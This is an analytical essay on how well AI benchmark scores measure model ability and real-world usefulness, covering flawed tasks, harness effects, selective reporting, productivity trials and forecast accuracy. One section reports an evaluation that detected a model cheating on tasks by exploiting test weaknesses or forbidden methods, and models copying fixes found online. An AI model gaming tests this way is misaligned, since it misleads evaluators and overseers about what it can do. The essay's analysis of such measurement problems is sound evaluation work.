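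Some of these faults make scores too high. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The other broken tasks, about 25% of the total, should be very hard to pass. A model that failed all of those could score at most about 75%, but the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the top model must have passed at least 35 or so tasks that the engineers considered unfair. The engineers may have been too strict, the model may have guessed well, or it may have had information that it wasn't supposed to have.

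Expert review doesn't reliably catch flawed tasks. Three engineers had already approved every task in SWE-bench Verified. AI models now make checking for errors cheaper, but the 49-task gap between the two reviews of SWE-bench Pro suggests that even careful checkers disagree about what counts as broken.

### Looking up answers and cheating

A model with tools can find an answer during the test even if it didn't see the answer in training. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, examined attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. According to an account of the study in Hyrax (2026), a company blog, 63% of the model's successful attempts took the fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor blocked access to both, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

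The score fell much less than the 63% suggests. About 55 of the original 87 points came from attempts that found the fix, but the model lost only 14 points when it couldn't look, so it could probably solve about three quarters of the tasks where it had found the fix by itself. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because of copied solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

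Looking things up is sometimes a legitimate part of solving a benchmark problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* allows web search because the problems aren't public and because finding a useful theorem is part of a mathematician's work. Programmers also search the web, so a coding test that blocks web access may underestimate how useful a model is to them.

Models can also exploit weaknesses in the test itself or use methods that the rules forbid. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

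| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Every way of scoring an attempt in which the model cheated has a problem. Counting it as a failure can make the time horizon too short, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The highest horizon estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. Even at the fastest of METR's three growth rates, that difference equals 13 months of progress.

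METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. It concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly because of the long-term trend. That seems a sensible judgement, but because it relies partly on the trend, a forecaster can't use it as evidence that the trend continued. Better detection would reduce the problem, although no test can correct for cheating that its operators fail to notice. Clearer instructions would also help; METR thinks that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

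### Harnesses that hide ability

Benchmark scores are too low when the test conditions keep a model from showing what it can do, a problem called under-elicitation. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, which surprised OpenAI because the model had finished much longer video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

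OpenAI changed the harness to keep the model's reasoning and to summarize old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to a sixth of what it had been. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the ARC Prize Foundation later made a similar comparison with GPT-6 Astra on games that aren't public and found an even larger gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the "provider adapter" keeps the reasoning and shortens long conversations.

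| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than its best result with the standard harness. The adapter also cost less at every effort level. In the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness keeps.

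The foundation defends its standard harness by arguing that it treats all companies' models alike and that a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. OpenAI argues that tests should use the same settings as its products. The standard harness seems better for comparing companies. The adapter is more informative about what a system can do in practice, since it gives away no answers and few customers would choose to delete a model's reasoning.

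Technical failures can also make a score too low. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that connection errors affected 8 of 48 problems when Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4, and that problems with such errors were generally marked zero. Those eight problems could have added up to 17 percentage points to its score of 2%, but Grok 4 solved only about one of the other 40, so the real loss was probably small. In November 2025, Epoch also raised the limit on how much text models could process by a factor of ten, after seeing more models reach it.

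Testers can try several harnesses and larger budgets, but they never know whether they have found the best setup. Any score is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do with better support. Testers can at least check that a common harness isn't unusually weak. The Center for AI Safety did this in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by reproducing OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 before comparing models.

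### Choosing which scores to publish

Developers decide which results to advertise. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9% but omits its 62.7% score with the standard harness. News coverage then compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison without mentioning the harness. The comparison implied a gain of 92 points, but the gain was 55 points when both models used the standard harness.

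Publishing only the best of several attempts raises a score even if each attempt is fair. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 41 problems. Its score will average 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/41), or 7.8 points. The best of ten independent attempts will average about 1.5 standard deviations above 50%, or 62%. A developer who tests ten equally good versions of a model and reports only the highest score therefore gains an average of about 12 points by luck.

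The same bias affects announcements that an AI system has solved a famous open problem, because the public rarely hears about failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) avoided this bias in *FrontierMath Erdős* by fixing the problems and the budget in advance. They gave five AI systems the same 68 unsolved mathematical problems and $300 to spend on each. Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other systems solved none.

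A company can also train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark's without using the actual questions, which raises the score faster than the ability it is meant to measure. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports record scores only on private or semi-private tasks to reduce this risk. With the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, while its official score was 7.8%. Training on the public games could explain the gap, but so could easier public games. Hidden tasks offer only limited protection, because a company that knows the format can make thousands of similar puzzles to train on.

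### Saturation

On the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June 2026 and Astra scored 97.6% in September. Two of the 43 problems are public and don't count, so the models solved 36 and 40 of the remaining 41. If two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap of four or more problems about one time in five. A better model than Astra could solve only one more problem. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra later solved the only Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

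Under the logistic formula behind the ECI, raising a benchmark score from 98% to 99% takes about 17 times as much extra capability as raising it from 50% to 51%. Small accidents, such as one badly worded problem, can easily hide that much added capability, so the last few points are a poor measure of what a model can do.

A benchmark with faulty tasks may saturate well below 100%. Models had perhaps solved all the fair tasks in SWE-bench Verified when a fifth of its tasks remained unsolved. Having people solve the tasks first helps show that they are fair. At least two members of the public solved each task in ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, so a model's failures there can't be due to impossible puzzles. This check is easy for visual puzzles, but not for mathematics problems that take specialists days.

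A score on a saturated benchmark also gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, and the benchmark has no harder levels to test how much more it can do. ARC Prize doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

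### Tasks chosen because models fail them

When a benchmark saturates, researchers build a harder one from tasks that current models can't do. That choice of tasks partly explains why scores on the new benchmark rise steeply from near zero.

A benchmark score can understate a model's ability through bad luck when the designer selects tasks that the model failed. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and the designer keeps only those it fails on a single attempt, about 50 tasks remain. The model's score on them is 0% by construction. A new model with the same ability would solve about 25 of them, so the score would rise from 0% to 50% without any progress. Testing the model several times before choosing the tasks reduces this effect.

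Another reason is the S-shape of the logistic curve. If capability grows at a steady rate, the score *s* rises at a speed proportional to *s*(1 − *s*). This product is 0.25 at a score of 50% but only 0.03 at 3%. The score will rise more than eight times as fast in the middle as near the bottom, which looks like an acceleration even though capability is growing at the same rate. Astra's 3% on the Erdős problems could be followed by a sudden climb like this.

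Choosing difficult tasks also tends to collect faulty ones, since no model can solve a task with a wrong answer key. This selection guarantees that scores on a new benchmark start low, but not that models will ever master it. Better models are very likely a large part of the reason for SWE-bench Pro's rise to 80.3% in eight months.

### Wrong levels and wrong trends

If every time horizon estimate is off by the same percentage, the doubling time doesn't change. But a constant error in benchmark scores can distort the trend, because scores can't exceed the test's maximum.

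Suppose that no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The record scores of 74.9% and 80.9% would then be 90% and 97% of the solvable tasks. On the logistic scale, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), that is a gain of 1.25, compared with 0.35 for the raw scores. The faulty tasks would have hidden more than two thirds of the progress and made it look as if models had stalled. This calculation overstates the correction, since GPT-5.2 did pass some nearly impossible tasks, perhaps from memory. Even so, the slowdown on SWE-bench Verified was poor evidence of a slowdown in AI.

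Whether an error counts as constant can depend on the scale. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In raw percentages, a one-point difference between models on the old test corresponded to a 1.3-point difference on the new one. In logistic units the ratio was 0.98, so the new test looked harder by a fixed amount. Six models are too few to settle which description is right.

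Errors that change over time are worse for a forecast than constant ones. Contamination probably grows as people discuss a public benchmark online, which makes progress look too fast. More cheating could also make progress look too fast, or too slow if testers count it as failure. Better harnesses raise scores too, although part of that gain is real if users get the same harness. Corrections to a benchmark make scores jump. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the original Tier 4 and Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected one, so nobody can tell from these two scores alone how much of the 50-point difference came from the models.

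Forecasters can separate gains in model ability from the effects of new test conditions by retesting older models under those conditions. Epoch reran some recent models when it raised FrontierMath's text limit, and ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both harnesses. But retesting is expensive, and it is impossible once a company withdraws an old model. A single ARC-AGI-3 run with Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000.

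## Do higher benchmark scores mean more useful work?

SWE-bench Verified measures how often a model can write code that passes certain tests in 12 Python projects. Employers and forecasters usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model could do a programmer's job. A benchmark can have sound tasks, no leaked answers and a suitable harness, and still not support conclusions about that broader ability if it lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it is supposed to represent.

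Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a benchmark score supports a conclusion only when combined with further assumptions, and that one false assumption can undermine the conclusion even if the others are true. Broader conclusions need more assumptions. Someone who expects a model to do equally well on other coding tests is assuming that its performance holds up when the tasks and the scoring method change. Someone who concludes that the model is good at programming is also assuming that the tests capture the essential parts of programming. A manager who replaces programmers with the model also needs to know how much harm its mistakes would do.

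Psychologists use the term construct underrepresentation when a test leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure. A coding benchmark has this fault if the model never has to find out what the customer wants. Construct irrelevance means that the score partly reflects something other than the intended ability, such as skill at guessing what a grader will check.

The best error rate on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. When researchers later rebuilt the test with new images gathered in the same way, models did 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is good evidence of which models recognize images better, but much weaker evidence of how often a model will be right elsewhere. If coding benchmarks behave similarly, a record score is a good reason to expect the new model to be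 more useful than the last one, but a poor guide to how much of a job the model can do.

Claims about general intelligence need the most support, because they require a theory of what general intelligence is and how it produces measurable behaviour. No such theory of language models has passed rigorous tests. The US defence research agency DARPA adopted benchmarks in the late 1980s partly to avoid grand claims about general intelligence and fund progress on concrete problems, but researchers now use benchmark scores to make those claims.

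### Passing the tests and passing review

In a real project, a patch (a proposed code change) that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests would still need a maintainer's approval. In a study published in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches by five AI models. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and didn't tell the maintainers which were which.

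The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some of their decisions were a matter of taste. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even then, the models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than with the automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style, but others didn't fix the original problem or broke other code.

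The result is evidence against the idea that a model scoring 60% can handle 60% of a project's problems. METR doesn't claim that it shows a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a programmer would normally revise a patch after criticism, and better prompts could probably prevent many of the rejections.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Scores from the maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from the tests, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that set records at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Both estimates are compatible with a gap that is widening, stable or shrinking.

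### Does AI make programmers faster?

Randomized trials measure usefulness more directly, by comparing people's work with and without AI. METR's first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), had 16 programmers do 246 tasks on well-known open-source projects they regularly worked on. The programmers chose the tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

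METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced task time by 18% for the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. The confidence intervals run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning programmers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both include zero.

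The true effect was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were the least likely to be in the trial. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

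Withholding tasks from a trial could hide a large saving. Suppose a programmer has seven tasks that take 10 hours each with or without AI, and three that take 20 hours each without it and 2 with it. AI reduces the total from 130 hours to 76, a saving of 42%. If the programmer withholds the three long tasks, the trial will show no saving. METR thinks the actual bias is smaller, because only a minority of programmers and tasks seem to be missing.

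Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's own estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and separated the speed of their work from its value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart ten times faster, but gain little if the chart wasn't important. The median reported speedup was 3 times, and the median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Respondents estimated that the gain in value had been 1.3 times a year earlier and expected it to be 2.5 times a year later.

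These figures may well be too high. In the first trial, programmers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating. About 2% of people invited by email responded, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

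### More code, fewer releases

Company records cover far more work than trials can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project has accepted). The company put no limit on AI spending, so conditions were unusually favourable.

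The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of this rise may have had causes other than AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that adopting AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Two stricter methods give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

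He et al. found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, the opposite of what would be expected if developers had met their public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance. More code was therefore reaching the company's products, although the study couldn't measure what that code was worth.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also measures a later stage of the work, the release of software that users can install. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside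 the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Output after adopting AI, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage, from 180% more commits to 30% more releases. A count of releases could miss some progress, because each release may now contain more. But Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps on four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, with no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. Either many of them are poor, or users need time to find the good ones, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies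 build for internal use.

### Evidence from other kinds of work

Software is probably the field where AI helps most, so gains elsewhere could be smaller. In a randomized trial of 153 novices by Hong and colleagues (2026), four people with access to AI (5.2%) completed a sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). This result makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models gave novices a very large benefit, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate one.

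In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that agents can be much better at running experiments, a skill that is easy to test, than at deciding which experiments would answer the question.

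Some newer benchmarks test AI on paid work. In OpenAI's GDPval, models produce reports, spreadsheets and other work products from 44 occupations, and experts compare them with a professional's. In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional on nearly half the tasks. The Remote Labor Index, released a month later by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures how often AI agents complete whole freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. The best agent did so on 2.5% of them.

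Those levels are a year old and may not reflect current systems. The contrast is still informative because the agents came from the same period. A freelance project is usually longer than a GDPval task and has more parts that can go wrong, which probably explains much of the difference. METR suspects that a version of GDPval would also overstate how useful agents are in real workflows, as SWE-bench Verified did.

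### Why the gains shrink

Some of the gap arises because benchmark designers favour tasks that a program can mark, and much valuable work can't be marked that way. SWE-bench tests can check that a function returns the right value, but not that the next programmer will understand the code. The choice of tasks can also leave out the discussion in which people decide what to build. OpenAI points out that the bug reports and code changes behind benchmarks like SWE-bench often came from long exchanges between a project's members.

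Missing context is a related cause. A benchmark task has to include enough information for a stranger to solve it, whereas an employee's assignments depend on things that colleagues know but never wrote down. AI's disadvantage should be greatest against people who know their projects well, as those in the first METR trial did. Similarly, He et al. found that AI adoption raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic reports that success with its coding agent, Claude Code, depends on how well the user understands the problem, not on whether they trained as a programmer. If so, an agent's usefulness depends partly on the user's ability, which a test of the agent alone won't measure.

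Long jobs also require much higher reliability per step than short tasks. If a job has *n* steps that each succeed independently with probability *p*, and nobody corrects errors, the whole job succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, a 100-step job succeeds only 37% of the time (0.99^100). To succeed 90% of the time, the agent would need about 99.9% per step.

Both assumptions strongly affect the result. An agent that noticed and fixed nine in ten of its mistakes would raise its effective reliability from 99% to 99.9% per step, and its success rate on the whole job from 37% to 90%. If errors tend to occur together because some jobs are too hard for the agent, it will complete more jobs without error than the formula predicts.

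The same arithmetic can make progress on useful work look sudden. Raising the success rate per step from 98% to 99% looks like a small gain on a benchmark of single steps, but it nearly triples the success rate on the 100-step job, from 13% to 37%. A saturated benchmark of short tasks could therefore hide large gains in usefulness.

Human review limits output even when the AI's work is good. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, as the share they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

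Demirer and colleagues model this kind of bottleneck with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor substitute for the other. If both inputs have equal weight, an assumption made here only for illustration, output *Y* at one stage is

*Y* = (½*X*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3),

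where *X* is the amount of code and *H* is the human effort of checking and releasing it. Both start at 1, so *Y* is also 1. If *X* rises to 10 and *H* stays the same, *Y* rises to only 1.26. Even unlimited code would leave it at about 1.26, because people still have to do their part.

Slow adoption delays the benefits further. The company in He and colleagues' study took ten months to roughly double its output, despite a direct instruction and unlimited access to AI tools. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and reached twice their earlier output only after about nine months. By then they were also using the tools far more heavily. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 the following April. Companies with tight budgets, older code or reluctant staff would probably take longer.

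### Would better models close the gap?

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that these studies describe models that are out of date. The maintainers reviewed nothing newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR's second trial used the tools of late 2025, and He and colleagues' data end in April 2026. None of the studies includes GPT-6 Astra. If usefulness lags behind scores by about a year, AI systems could be very useful soon despite today's disappointing field results.

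There is good evidence that AI is becoming more useful. The closest thing to a comparison over time comes from the ten programmers who took part in both METR trials. AI slowed down the original group in early 2025, but the returning members seemed to be faster with it later that year. The size of the change is very uncertain because of the wide intervals and the missing tasks. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects with each generation of tools, and the gains coincided with major model launches.

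It is harder to tell whether the newest models caused the later gains at the company He and colleagues studied. Output rose after the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but developers were also using AI more each month. When He and colleagues tested a fake release date, August 2025, they found an effect as large as those of the real releases. Their study therefore can't separate the effect of better models from that of more practice with AI.

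AI tools can also become more useful while the gap between coding activity and released software widens. In Demirer and colleagues' data, autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, while all three generations of tools together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. The gain in releases tripled, but the gain in commits grew fivefold, so a smaller share of the added coding reached users than with autocomplete alone.

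What happens next depends on which cause dominates. More capable models should make fewer mistakes over long jobs, and they may get better at asking for missing information. It is less clear that they will reduce the burden of review. AI could take over more of it, and at He and colleagues' company the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat while human review declined. But the reversal rate is a coarse measure of quality, because it would miss code that works today and is hard to maintain next year. Some developers are already accepting that risk. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations working on AI and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, though this gap disappeared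 after weighting by contributor. For people operating fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%.

What the gap implies about AGI also depends on its cause. If a model writes good code faster than a company can review it, the backlog doesn't make the model less capable. In that case, slow growth in releases is weak evidence against AGI defined by ability, but stronger evidence that transformative AI, which is defined by its effects, will take longer. Code that fails review because it doesn't solve the problem is evidence against both.

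Repeating the trials with current models would give better evidence, but this gets harder as the models improve. As AI saves more time, paying people to work without it costs more, and fewer people are willing to do it. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay.

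## How accurate have forecasts built on benchmarks been?

Enough time has passed to check many forecasts of benchmark scores and some forecasts of the effects of AI progress, such as higher company revenue and faster research. It helps to check the two kinds separately, because a forecaster can be right about a score and wrong about its consequences.

### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of June each year from 2022 to 2025. The two most notable benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU.

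The forecasters expected the record on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) reports that the record reached 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, where the best model scored about 68%. Their forecasts had given results this high very low probability. They did better on the other two benchmarks, slightly underestimating progress on video recognition and overestimating it on images altered to fool a classifier.

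The size of the MATH error depends heavily on the date the forecasts resolved. The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a model Google announced that same day. A day earlier the record was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The same forecasters had predicted just over 50% for 2025, three years after Minerva reached that level.

Better-paid forecasters also underestimated progress on MATH. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict MATH scores in 2026. Minerva scored 50.3% in 2022, which was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may explain part of the MMLU error, but Samotsvety's forecast had no such limit.

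Forecasts for the following year were much better. Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) compares them with the results. The MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and the MMLU score was at the 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated the MMLU score for a second time.

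Steinhardt also looked at the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong records) made forecasts in 2022 and tried to persuade each other. Its questions were about 2024 and 2030, so he used Metaculus's 2023 forecasts as a stand-in for the 2024 results. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the result on MMLU would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%. If the original forecasts were well calibrated, all four probabilities should be near 5%.

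He ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the tournament's experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind. He was judging himself and his rivals, mostly on two tests, but the ranking suggests that knowing the field helped. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, apparently unaware that Minerva had already reached 50%.

### Testing a formula on past data

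Backtesting checks a forecasting method by fitting it to older data and comparing its predictions with newer results that are already known. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested six methods on 38 language models. They split the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then fitted it to the first two to predict the third, and so on.

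Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training compute. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as a weighted combination of scores on other benchmarks or the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for record-setting models, in percentage points.

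| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

With an intermediate measure *z*, the method fits a straight line and then an S-curve:

*z* = *cx* + *d*, and score = σ(*ez* + *f*),

where *x* is the release date or the logarithm of compute. Substituting the first equation into the second gives σ(*ecx* + *ed* + *f*), which is the same kind of curve that the direct methods fit. The intermediate measure therefore doesn't change the shape of the forecast. It helps because the second step can use every model, while the direct methods use only the few that set records.

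The backtest is weaker evidence than it may appear from the table. Some of the test periods were only two months long, and the benchmarks were question-and-answer tests, not the agent tasks that Pimpale and colleagues later forecast. Picking the best of six methods after seeing the results also tends to overstate that method's accuracy. For their real forecasts, they used the second-best method, which was based on release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings, because the data for the best one weren't available for many leading models.

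### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Pimpale and colleagues published predictions for January 2026, which can be compared with survey forecasts of scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the survey's medians and most of the outcomes below. Cybench tests cybersecurity skills, and OSWorld tests simple computer use.

| Benchmark | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Best score |
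|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 81% |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | no forecast | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | no forecast | 40.7% |

The formula did slightly better than the survey on the two benchmarks they share. Its errors were 6 and 16 points, while the survey's were 7 and 20. The formula's errors are in line with the 9.5-point error in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues also made lower forecasts, such as 54% on SWE-bench Verified, for models running in their own simple harness. These forecasts are hard to check against published records because developers and other testers use more elaborate harnesses.

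Faults in the benchmarks complicate two of these results. The forecast for FrontierMath looks almost perfect, but it was for the original version, and scores rose when Epoch AI corrected the problems in 2026. Forecasters had predicted the published score well, but not how much of the mathematics the models could do. Pimpale and colleagues' curve for SWE-bench Verified assumed a maximum of 100%, but faulty tasks could have kept scores below about 84%. The forecasts of 87% and 88% may therefore have been too high because of the faulty tasks rather than slow AI progress.

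The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, but the best result was 33%. The model with that result solved 5 of the 15 problems in a single set. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five about one time in twenty, and the chance that at least one of several such models would do so is higher. The panel probably underestimated progress, but 15 problems are too few to tell by how much.

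Forecasts of time horizons have also needed quick revision. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a forecaster writes that their mid-January prediction of the 50% time horizon for 2026 already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

In these examples, forecasters underestimated scores more often than they overestimated them. The errors were smaller in 2025 than in 2022, but the benchmarks and forecasters were different, so this may not mean that people have become better at forecasting.

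### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario depicts AI taking over all coding work in early 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. It also predicts revenue, investment and the speed of AI research, so its accuracy can be checked against AI's effects as well as benchmark scores.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. It estimated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario, and concluded that actual progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. One of the predictions it got wrong was the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which it had predicted would be three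 to nine months and now estimated at zero to two months.

The group graded its own predictions and may have been generous, but its headline figure isn't the most flattering one. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. The group averaged by category instead because seven of the 15 were about compute and would have dominated the result.

The results for individual quantities vary widely:

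- **SWE-bench Verified:** The scenario had the record rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The faulty tasks may explain some of this too.
- **Time horizon:** The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's timelines model that matched the scenario. Compared with the curve that the group had originally published, which contained an error, the pace was only 0.66.
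- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Respondents to the end-2025 survey had underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.
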